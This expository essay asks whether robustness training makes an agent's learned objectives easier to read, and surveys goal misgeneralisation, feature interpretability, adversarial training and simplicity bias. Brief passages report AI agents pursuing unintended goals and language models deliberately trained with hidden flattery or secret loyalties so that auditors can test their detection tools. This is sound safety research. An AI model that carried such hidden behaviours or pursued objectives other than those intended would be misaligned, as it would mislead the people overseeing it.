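# Does training for robustness make an agent's learned objectives more legible?

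## What are a learned objective, legibility and robustness training?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs score well on some measure, and nobody writes down the rules the network follows. Robustness training is any training that aims to keep performance up when something disturbs the network's inputs, surroundings or weights. Legibility is how accurately a person can tell, from a network's internals or behaviour, what it responds to and pursues.

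Engineers mostly use robustness training to make systems reliable, but it might also make them more legible. A network that has to keep working under disturbance does badly if it relies on fragile cues, so it may come to use fewer, steadier ones, which people may find easier to recognise. If the network controls an agent, people may then find it easier to see what goal the agent is pursuing.

### Policy, reward and learned objective

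An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to its actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write a policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. In reinforcement learning, the designer also supplies a reward, a number that depends on what the agent does, and training adjusts the weights so that the policy collects more reward.

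A learned objective is what a trained agent's behaviour is in fact directed at, which may differ from the reward used in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A simulated mouse earns its reward by reaching cheese in a maze, and throughout training the cheese is in the upper right corner. A policy that seeks the cheese and a policy that seeks the corner earn the same reward there, so the reward can't favour one over the other. The two policies behave differently only when the cheese is somewhere else, and in this experiment the mouse then went to the corner. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an objective other than the intended one, is called goal misgeneralisation.

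*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the behavioural objective, which a system's behaviour appears to optimise, from an objective that the system uses in an internal search for good actions. Perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, would recover the behavioural objective. A learned objective doesn't require any internal search. A mouse that reaches the corner through simple reflexes still has the corner as its learned objective, though a person who looked inside the mouse for a stored goal might not find one.

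### Four senses of legibility

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, often as a direction in its activations, the numbers its layers compute. Furriness could be a feature of an image classifier. In the simplest sense, a network is legible if people can name its features correctly. Researchers test a name by using it to predict the feature's responses. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a language model reads a description of a feature and predicts, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the feature will respond to each token (a word or piece of a word) in some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

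Human raters can judge descriptions too, but studies have often shown them only the inputs that activate a feature most. Suppose a feature responds only to black dogs but its description is "dogs". Every top input fits the description, so raters never see that brown dogs don't activate the feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) treats this as a flaw in the older studies and measures the correlation across all inputs instead.

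A network can also be legible because it has few features to read. Researchers usually count features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, gave the same prompts to two versions of the small language model GPT-2, one with adversarial training and one without, and counted the dictionary entries that became active at the words that mattered for the task. The count depends on the unit, and SAE entries are not the only reasonable choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE entries. Even a network that relies on only ten features could be hard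 to read if nobody can describe them.

In another sense, a network is legible if people can trace its computation. A circuit is the part of that computation that is enough to reproduce a given behaviour to a stated degree. One of Elimadi's tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The method ranks the connections between the network's components by estimated importance and keeps the top ones. It then gives every other connection the value it would have if the two names were swapped. Faithfulness is 0 if the network does no better than when all its connections have these swapped values, and 1 if it recovers its full performance. The measure of traceability is the smallest number of connections needed to reach a chosen faithfulness, such as 0.9. A network that uses few features can still need many connections,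 because the features may interact along many overlapping paths. Elimadi's adversarially trained model used fewer features, but its circuit was smaller only when the required faithfulness was high.

The last sense concerns the objective itself. Researchers who study robots and planning agents ask how well an observer can infer a goal from behaviour. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) measures the legibility of an action as the probability that a person assigns to one particular goal $g$ after watching part of the agent's path $\xi$. By Bayes' rule,

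$$P(g \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid g)\,P(g),$$

where $P(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and $P(\xi \mid g)$ is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take that path. While the cheese stays in the corner, the cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mouse take the same paths, so the observer can watch a thousand runs and learn nothing about which one it is. The rule also compares only the goals on the observer's list. As *Explicability?* (2018) points out, that list may not contain the agent's real goal, and the observer can then grow confident in a wrong answer.

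One way to test legibility in language models is to plant a behaviour for an investigator to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and had an AI investigator examine them with various tools. The investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could score the guesses against it, which is not possible with an ordinary model. However, a planted habit such as flattery is easier to find than a goal that an agent pursues over many steps.

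Arghal and colleagues write that "there is no established methodology" for reliably attributing goals to agents. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that an objective measure is possible at all. A mouse that walks through a maze to a piece of cheese could want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behavior fits all three. This objection seems strongest for fine distinctions. An experimenter can still move the cheese to find out whether the mouse is seeking the cheese or a corner of the maze, and such coarse differences may often be the ones that matter for safety.

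### Three kinds of robustness training

Adversarial training deals with altered inputs. A change to a photograph that no person would notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label, and adversarial training exposes the network to such changes while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the aim as a "min-max" problem:

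$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \quad\text{with}\quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

In the formula, $W$ is the worst-case loss, $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. The alteration is $\delta$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations that the adversary may make. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, so the inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging permitted alteration. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs of inputs and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the search for the weights $\theta$ that make the average worst-case loss as low as possible. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) writes the limit on the adversary explicitly, as $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. With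 $p=\infty$, the most common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

In practice, training alternates between the two problems. An attack alters the input in several small steps that raise the loss, bringing the input back inside $\mathcal{S}$ after each step. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss on that altered input. If the worst-case loss ends up close to zero, the network resists every alteration in $\mathcal{S}$, but this doesn't guarantee that it resists alterations outside $\mathcal{S}$. Words can't be changed in small increments as pixel values can, so Elimadi's attack on GPT-2 altered the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

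Domain randomisation trains agents to cope with varied environments by randomly changing the look or physics of a simulation during training. The changes are usually random rather than chosen by an adversary, and training improves the policy's average result across them. The protection this gives depends on what varies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent in the video game CoinRun coped with new coin positions after training on a wider range of them. Langosco and colleagues had varied the layout of the levels but always put the coin at the far end, and their agents did not learn to go for the coin.

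The remaining kind of robustness training deals with changes to the weights. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights around which small changes barely raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an optimiser that looks for flat minima by lowering the loss at a nearby worst-case point in weight space. The connection with features is less obvious here, because a small change to the weights leaves every cue in the data as predictive as it was, whereas an adversary who alters images can make a fragile cue mislead the network. Expecting flat minima to mean fewer features therefore requires a separate argument.

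### Robust and non-robust features

The idea that adversarial training selects among features has a precise form in Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Take a task with two classes, where the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is then any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$. It is robust if it stays useful after the adversary has done its worst:

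$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations, and "inf" is the lowest value the adversary can force. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ear shape has a correlation of 0.6 with the label "cat" and that the adversary can lower it by 0.1. A faint texture has a correlation of 0.7, but the adversary can lower it by 1.0. Nothing in ordinary training discourages use of the texture, which is the better predictor. Under attack, the correlation falls to 0.5 for ear shape and to −0.3 for the texture, which then points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training as a way to stop the classifier from learning useful but non-robust combinations of features.

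The definition covers any function of the input, whether or not a network computes it. Researchers who use SAEs look for features inside a particular network, so a result about features in the defined sense may not apply to the features they find. Some adversarial examples may also have nothing to do with features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. If training only repairs these blind spots, a network could become more robust and keep all its features.

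### The argument in three links

The argument from robustness to legible objectives has three steps, and each could fail on its own:

1. Robustness training removes features, above all the fragile ones.
2. People can read the features that remain.
3. Readable features reveal the agent's objective.

Adversarial training removes features, much as the definitions predict. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that, in toy models, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones did, and that the dropped features were the non-robust ones. (Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions.) The paper leaves open whether anything similar makes real models easier to interpret.

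*Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey by Räuker, Ho, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper and colleagues, links robustness and interpretability in both directions: "More interpretable DNNs [deep neural networks] are more robust to adversaries" and "More robust networks are more interpretable". For the first claim, the survey cites, among other work, methods that constrain how a network's output responds to small changes in each part of the input. Researchers designed some of these methods to make explanations clearer and others to resist attacks, but they tend to help with both. For the second, it cites adversarially trained classifiers, whose neurons yield clearer pictures when researchers generate images to excite them. These classifiers are also better models of the human visual system.

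We would expect this pattern if the fragile features were also the unreadable ones, but also if both kinds of method simply made networks smoother. We can't tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right. Räuker and colleagues themselves warn that interpretations are hypotheses, which count only so far as their predictions hold up, and only for the kind of data they have been tested on.

Most of the support comes from images, and Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns against extending it to other kinds of data. Adversarially trained image classifiers often have features that people find easier to interpret, but Cresswell cites work on text and audio to argue that robust features there need not match patterns that people perceive. Adversarial training can then make a model's behaviour harder to explain. A plausible reason for the difference is that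 Mądry and colleagues chose the permitted alterations for images to reflect what looks similar to a person, so a feature that survives them has a good chance of being visible to a person. Small changes to the numbers that represent a word are not tied to human perception in this way.

Even when a network's features are clear, they may not reveal its objective. In the maze, the cheese and the upper right corner are both easy to see and name, and slight changes to the pixels disturb neither, so adversarial training would put no pressure on the network to drop either. A person who read the mouse's network without error might find a feature for each and still not know which one determines where the mouse goes. Räuker and colleagues make a similar point about probes, small models that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never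 uses that property. Moving the cheese around during training would help more, but mainly because going to the corner would no longer reliably earn reward. That changes which objective the mouse is likely to learn, but it may not make the objective any easier to read.

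## Which features do networks prefer, and can people read them?

Robustness training can only remove features that a network would otherwise use, and a network may use few features after ordinary training. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest function or feature that fits the training data, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour works for almost every picture except those of polar bears. Shape would work better, but colour is the simpler rule. If people also found the simplest features easiest to recognise, simplicity bias would make networks more legible even without robustness training.

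### What counts as simple

Shah and colleagues define simplicity by the shape of a classifier's decision boundary, the line or surface that separates its two classes. A feature is simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can classify inputs as accurately as that feature allows. The boundary needs only one piece if all the bears have low values of a feature and all the swans have high ones, but it needs four if bears and swans alternate in five bands along the feature.

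Another definition looks at how much of the input the network uses. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, take a projection $P$ that keeps only a few directions of the input, and a projection $P_\perp$ that keeps all the others. A network $f$ is simple in their sense if, for any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$f(Px_1 + P_\perp x_2) \approx f(x_1).$$

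The left side is a spliced input that takes a few directions from $x_1$ and the rest from $x_2$, and the network responds to it as it would to $x_1$. The definition also requires that a second network, trained only on the discarded directions, can reach high accuracy. Otherwise, the first network would have discarded only useless information.

The oldest idea is that a function is simple if a short program can compute it. The length of the shortest such program is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can calculate this in general, so researchers approximate it by how well the function's outputs compress. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that a network with random weights usually computes a function that is simple in this sense.

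Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn description length into a prediction about which feature a network will use. Their idealised learner picks the model $p$ that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\big],$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $N$ is the number of training examples. The last factor is the average number of extra bits per label that the model costs because its predictions $p_x$ differ from the true probabilities $p^*_x$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per example, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.1. The totals are equal at 2,250 examples. With less data the colour rule is cheaper overall, and with more data the shape rule is.

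All these definitions apply to a single trained model or feature. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory instead measured the simplicity of whole classes of models, and proved that this simplicity led to good performance on new data. There is no such proof for the newer definitions.

### The slab experiments

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they knew how complex each feature was. Each example has 50 coordinates and a positive or negative label. In one dataset, the first coordinate is linear, with positive examples between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1. The other 49 are "5-slabs", along which the two classes alternate in five separate bands. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly by itself. A second dataset has one 5-slab and 49 7-slabs, so the 5-slab is its simplest feature.

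To find out which coordinates a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across the test examples, which broke their connection with the label. Performance should fall to chance if the network depends on the shuffled coordinates and stay the same if it doesn't use them. Shuffling the one simple coordinate lowered the networks' scores to about 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling all 49 complex coordinates left the score at 1.00 and hardly changed the networks' raw outputs. The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide network with 249 complex coordinates and one simple one.

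The networks were able to learn the slabs: when the researchers removed the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the complex ones. The networks also preferred the simple coordinate when it was less accurate. In another version, the linear coordinate could give the right label only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab was still perfect. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and got about 95% of the test examples right.

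An image version paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

This narrow reliance made the networks fragile. A classifier's margin is the distance from an example to the nearest point on the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the answer. The margin of a classifier that averaged over all $d$ coordinates would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, because an attacker would have to alter many coordinates at once, but a network that uses one coordinate doesn't get this benefit. When the researchers searched for a single small change that would fool the networks on many inputs, 99.6% of that change was on the linear coordinate. They also proved, for a network with one hidden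 layer and a simplified version of the data, that training makes the weights on the linear coordinate roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than those on the slab.

These results do not fit well with the idea that robust networks have fewer features. On the slab data, ordinary training produces a network that uses only one feature, and a more robust network would have to use more. According to Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training discards features that an attacker can turn against the correct label. In the slab data, however, an attacker can overcome any one feature with a small change, but not all of them together.

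### Adversarial training on the slabs

Shah and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training would make networks use the complex features. Ten of their 20 coordinates were 5-slabs with narrow gaps between the bands, and the other ten were 7-slabs with gaps three times as wide. A classifier that used all 20 could withstand any input change up to about 0.62 in length, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the simpler 5-slabs.

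Networks with 1,000 units per layer reached perfect accuracy under attacks of size 0.25. Shuffling the simple coordinates reduced their accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the complex ones had no effect. At attack sizes of 0.3 and above, where a robust network would have needed the complex coordinates, training collapsed and accuracy was 50% even on unaltered inputs. Networks with 200 units per layer failed at a smaller attack size, 0.2, and using more than 1,000 units did not help. The researchers attribute the collapse to optimisation problems, since the networks were large enough to represent the best solution and there was enough data to learn the 7-slabs.

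Below the threshold, adversarial training seems to have made the networks combine more simple features. The gaps in a single 5-slab are too narrow to withstand an attack of 0.25, so the robust networks must have used several. Ordinary networks probably use fewer. In another experiment, where all the coordinates were 5-slabs, networks with different random starting weights relied on different coordinates, which suggests that each had learned only some of them. This is a mixed result for legibility, because a person would have more features to read but none of the complicated ones.

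The researchers report the same pattern for the digits and vehicles. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to at least 98%, but the networks still did not use the vehicles. The table for this experiment gives accuracies near 50% when the vehicles are shuffled, which would mean the networks did use them. But it gives the same figure for ordinary networks, and the paper's other tests contradict that, so the column is probably mislabelled.

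### From slabs to photographs

The definition based on projections is useful for photographs, which have no labelled coordinates to shuffle. Morwani and colleagues passed images through a large pretrained network with fixed weights, then trained a small network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 numbers it produced for each image. On a two-class set of everyday photographs, the small network was 93.1% accurate. The researchers then spliced pairs of inputs, taking a single direction from one image and everything else from another. The small network gave the first image's label 89.9% of the time and agreed with the second image's label no more often than chance. For photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, three directions were enough to keep almost all of the accuracy.

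They also proved a more general version of the slab result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If the coordinates are independent given the label, and exactly one of them can separate the classes with a single cut, the trained network depends only on that coordinate, however many complex ones there are. The theorem assumes that training converges, along with other technical conditions.

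A network that depends on one direction may still be hard to read, because that direction is a weighted mixture of 2,048 numbers, each produced by a deep network, and nothing guarantees that the mixture matches anything a person has a word for. Using more of the input again improved robustness. When the researchers trained a second network without the directions the first had used and averaged the two, the pair coped better with random noise than two networks trained in the usual way.

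*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) re-examines how to measure simplicity bias in CLIP models, which are large networks trained to match images with text. An earlier method gradually blends one image into another and adds up how much the model's output changes along the way, counting less change as simpler. But a model can score as simple just because it responds weakly to everything. The paper instead uses the ratio of the model's sensitivity to low frequencies (broad, gradual changes across an image) to its sensitivity to high frequencies (fine detail). A higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias.

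As a model was made progressively smoother, the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, while the new ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, almost entirely because the model became less sensitive to fine detail. The stronger bias toward broad patterns helped on images from new sources but made the models easier to fool with most gradient-based attacks. People may find broad patterns easier to see than fine detail, but the ratio involves no human judgement, so it doesn't test this.

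### Architecture, optimiser and data

Simplicity bias can vary between neural networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) attributes it to a combination of architecture, starting weights and training. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of it to the activation function, the non-linear step that each unit applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. On images that combined a digit with a photograph, ReLU networks used only the digit. The researchers then searched for an activation function that favoured the photograph, and networks trained with it on the same images did shift towards the photograph. With long enough training they drifted back to the digit, so architecture only partly explains the bias.

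The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, also affects which features a network uses. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a widely used alternative that scales each weight's updates separately. On artificial data with one simple and one complex feature, networks trained with gradient descent used only the simple one, while those trained with Adam used both. Adam also did better on six datasets with misleading cues. Shah and colleagues had found that Adam made no difference. The results may disagree because Shah and colleagues' complex features had five or seven bands, while those in the newer study had three.

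Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, a newer optimiser used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit. Gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, and the networks it trained relied mainly on the handwriting. Muon learns features all at once, and its networks relied more on the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, gradient descent became more vulnerable to it than Muon.

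The amount of data can also change which feature a network uses, as the description-length formula predicts. Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5, with the digit's colour as a misleading cue. Networks with little data used colour, and those with more data used shape. In another version, each of several environments had its own set of small watermarks, which predicted the label better than shape did but took many examples to learn. Networks with a moderate amount of data used shape, and those with the most data used the watermarks, which would be useless in a new environment. Across all versions, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976.

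Most of these experiments used small networks and images, but transformers, the architecture behind language models, seem to have a similar bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that transformers typically learn patterns involving few inputs before those involving many. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), this bias can be strong enough that transformers fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets.

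### Simple for a network, simple for a person

All these studies measure what is simple for a network or a computer program. Marty and colleagues estimate a feature's description length from how many examples a network needs to learn it, and they note that the result depends on the assumptions built into the learning algorithm. People bring different assumptions, and most of us can recognise a bird's beak from almost any angle even though "beak" is a complicated function of the pixels.

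The bright pixel in the digit images is simple for a network but obscure to a person. A network can use it by giving a large weight to one position for each digit. A person would probably concentrate on the handwriting and might take the pixel for a speck of dust. The slab data is an even clearer example, because Shah and colleagues rotated it at random before training. The "simple" coordinate was therefore a weighted sum of all 50 numbers the network received, and someone reading those numbers would have little chance of spotting it.

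Other features are easy to read but are not the ones the designer wanted. Marty and colleagues describe the task of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, where waterbirds usually appear in front of water. A classifier that looks only at the background can do well, but it gets a waterbird on land wrong. Anyone can understand this shortcut once they know about it. Legibility is useful here because a person who finds the bad feature knows which photographs to test next.

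The upper right corner of the mouse's maze is a similar shortcut. Simplicity bias suggests that when two objectives earn the same reward, an agent may learn the one that is easier for its network to represent. This is an extrapolation, because the classifiers in these studies learned from fixed sets of examples, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

Adversarial training would not reliably separate readable features from obscure ones. The water shortcut and the corner of the maze would both survive it, and the bright pixel could too. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 1 on a background of 0, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, the limit that Shah and colleagues used for their images. The attacker could dim the pixel to 0.7 and brighten another digit's pixel to 0.3, but the original would still be brighter. If the original started at 0.5, the attacker could dim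 it to 0.2 and brighten the other to 0.3, and the cue would then point to the wrong digit.

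## Does robustness call for a simpler function or a more complex one?

The network keeps relying on the bright pixel after adversarial training only if the attacker can't change the pixel enough to mislead it. Similarly, which features a linear classifier keeps under robust training depends on how each feature's strength compares with the size of the attack, and sometimes it keeps very few. But some tasks require a robust classifier to be more complicated than an ordinary one, and adversarial training tends to need larger networks.

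### How robust training drops features

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate $x_i$ of its input by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results. It predicts the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, from the sign of the sum, so the score $y\sum_i w_i x_i$ is positive when the prediction is right.

Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$. The most damaging change moves each coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score, which costs the classifier $\varepsilon|w_i|$ per coordinate. The score after the attack is

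$$y\sum_i w_i x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Training against this attacker thus penalizes a classifier by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights. A feature's signal $a_i$ is the average of $y x_i$. A weight with the right sign adds $|w_i||a_i|$ to the average score, and the attack subtracts $\varepsilon|w_i|$. If $|a_i| < \varepsilon$, the attack subtracts more than the feature adds at any nonzero weight, so the best weight is zero.

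In a simple example, a classifier has one strong feature with a signal of 1 and 100 weak ones with a signal of 0.1 each, all with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. The most accurate linear classifier makes its weights proportional to the signals, so it uses all 101 features. Its score has an average of $1 + 100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2$ and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so it is right 92% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 84% of the time.

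Now let $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The penalty for the 101-feature classifier is $0.2 \times (1 + 100 \times 0.1) = 2.2$, which lowers its average score to −0.2 and its accuracy to 44%. The strong feature alone keeps an average score of 0.8 and an accuracy of 79%, and no other linear classifier does better under this attack. Robust training therefore uses one feature where ordinary training uses 101. Under a weaker attack, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, robust training keeps all the weak features but gives them smaller weights.

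*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a similar task, in which the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training gave a linear classifier with over 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs and under 1% on attacked ones, while adversarial training gave 95% on both. In the paper's linear classifiers of handwritten digits, ordinary training put weight even on pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold.

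### A different limit on the attacker

The result changes if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole alteration instead of to each coordinate. The strongest attack then pushes the input directly against the weights, which reduces the classifier's margin by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. In the example, this reduction is always 0.2 times the standard deviation of the noise in the score, whatever the weights are. Relative to that noise, the attack affects every linear classifier equally, so the best classifier without the attack is also the best under it. Accuracy under attack is 89% with all 101 features and 79% with the strong feature alone.

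An attacker with a per-coordinate limit of 0.2 can alter all 100 weak features by 0.2 each, which is twice their signal. If the limit of 0.2 instead applies to the total length of the change, an attacker who spreads it evenly can alter each feature by only 0.02. Using many features then protects against the attack, as it did in Shah and colleagues' slab data, where the limit was also on length. Robust training can therefore remove features or preserve them, depending on which alterations the designer defends against.

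### Sparse weights and sparse explanations

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved a related result about how weights change during training with a per-coordinate limit. They assumed a convex loss and features that are independent given the label. If a feature's signal is below $\varepsilon$, an average training step shrinks its weight, and shrinks it faster the weaker the signal is. A weight at zero still grows a little in the direction of its signal before later steps push it back, so the weights of weak features should hover near zero.

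They then tested whether adversarial training also produces shorter explanations. They used Integrated Gradients, which divides a model's output among the input coordinates. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and adds up each coordinate's effect on the output along the way. In a linear classifier, a coordinate with zero weight gets no share. The researchers used the Gini index to measure how concentrated the shares were. The index is 0 if all shares are equal and approaches 1 if a few coordinates have nearly everything.

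For comparison, they trained other models without an attacker, using $\ell_1$ regularisation, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. The table gives the average rise in the Gini index compared with ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Model | Adversarial training | $\ell_1$ regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Convolutional network | 0.06 (0.8%) | 0.004 (0.4%) |
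| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Convolutional network | 0.06 (4.7%) | 0.008 (3.4%) |
| Mushrooms | Logistic regression | 0.07 (1.5%) | 0.06 (2.5%) |
| Spam email | Logistic regression | 0.12 (0.9%) | 0.10 (0.3%) |

Adversarial training and a weight penalty have similar effects on logistic regression, as the derivation suggests, because the attack amounts to nearly the same penalty on the weights. In the convolutional networks, adversarial training concentrates the explanations much more than the weight penalty does. A weight deep inside a network doesn't belong to any one pixel, so shrinking it doesn't necessarily make the network ignore a pixel. Adversarial training alters the pixels themselves, so it penalises the network's dependence on them more directly.

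Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with an added penalty on explanations that change when the input changes slightly. A robust linear classifier should therefore give steadier explanations as well as shorter ones. For deep networks, the only evidence is a modest rise of 0.06 in the concentration of the shares. The explanations also concern pixels, so they don't measure how many features a network stores in its inner layers.

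### Tasks where simple classifiers are fragile

In the linear example, dropping the weak features leaves a strong one. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed tasks with no strong feature. In one, each coordinate equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49, and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5. Every feature has a signal of 0.02, far below the size of the attack, so a robust linear classifier would have to drop them all.

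Without an attacker, adding up the coordinates works very well. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 316. But the attacker can shift the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has a substantial error rate under this attack, however many coordinates there are.

A slightly more complex classifier solves the problem by rounding each coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding. The attacker can't push a +1 below 0.5, so rounding restores the original value. This classifier uses every coordinate and is as accurate under attack as the plain sum is without one. Rounding would not help in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the weak features take continuous values and an altered value looks like a genuine one. They proved that any classifier for that task, however complex, has at most 19% accuracy under attack if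 its ordinary accuracy is at least 99%.

Nakkiran's other construction makes the gap much larger. Draw a string $z$ of $n$ random bits and compute the label $g(z)$ with a function $g$ so hard that no algorithm running in less than exponential time can do noticeably better than guessing. The classifier receives the bits along with one extra coordinate, equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$:

$$x = (\varepsilon g(z),\, z), \qquad y = g(z).$$

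An ordinary classifier can read the label from the first coordinate without error. An attacker who can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can erase the label there, but if $\varepsilon$ is small, rounding still recovers the bits. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists, but it has to compute $g$, which takes exponential time.

Nakkiran acknowledges that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature. But the same problem arises if $g$ is merely too hard for networks of the size in use. The pictures of swans and bears would be a mild example if an attacker could alter colours freely, because the network would then have to learn the more complicated rule based on shape.

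### The law of robustness

Nakkiran chose tasks that were hard to solve robustly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a more general link between robustness and size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. A function with a small Lipschitz constant is smooth, so small alterations can't affect it much. For $n$ training examples with $d$ coordinates each and a model with $p$ parameters, their law is roughly

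$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. It applies to any model that fits noisy labels more closely than the true pattern would. Fitting $n$ labels at all takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry: a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs, as it does for high-dimensional Gaussian data. Such a function can't often be near $+1$ and also often near $-1$, so the chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging this gives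 the law.

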